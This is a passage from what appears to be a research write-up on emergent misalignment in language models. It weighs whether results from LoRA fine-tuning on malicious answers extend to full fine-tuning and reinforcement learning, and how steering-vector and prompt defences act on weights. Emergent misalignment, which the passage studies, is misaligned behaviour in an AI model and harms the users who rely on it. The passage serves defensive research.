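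This problem is less likely to affect Grant and colleagues' main experiments, because their training answers are openly malicious and their LoRA has a rank of 64. One of the effects they describe also has some support outside LoRA, because full fine-tuning changed the weights to offset the vector in Drake and Eberstadt's steering-away experiments. It is not known whether full fine-tuning makes this change in the same layers or leaves the same conditional traits behind.

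Reinforcement learning differs more from these experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that it can also cause emergent misalignment in reasoning models, but a vector or prompt then affects the training answers as well as the gradient, as in Kaczér and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Grant and colleagues' loss and gradient measurements all use fixed answers, so they can't show what either defence does to the weights when the answers change too. To find out, researchers would have to save models throughout a reinforcement learning run and repeat the measurements, with and without the defence, on the answers each saved model wrote.
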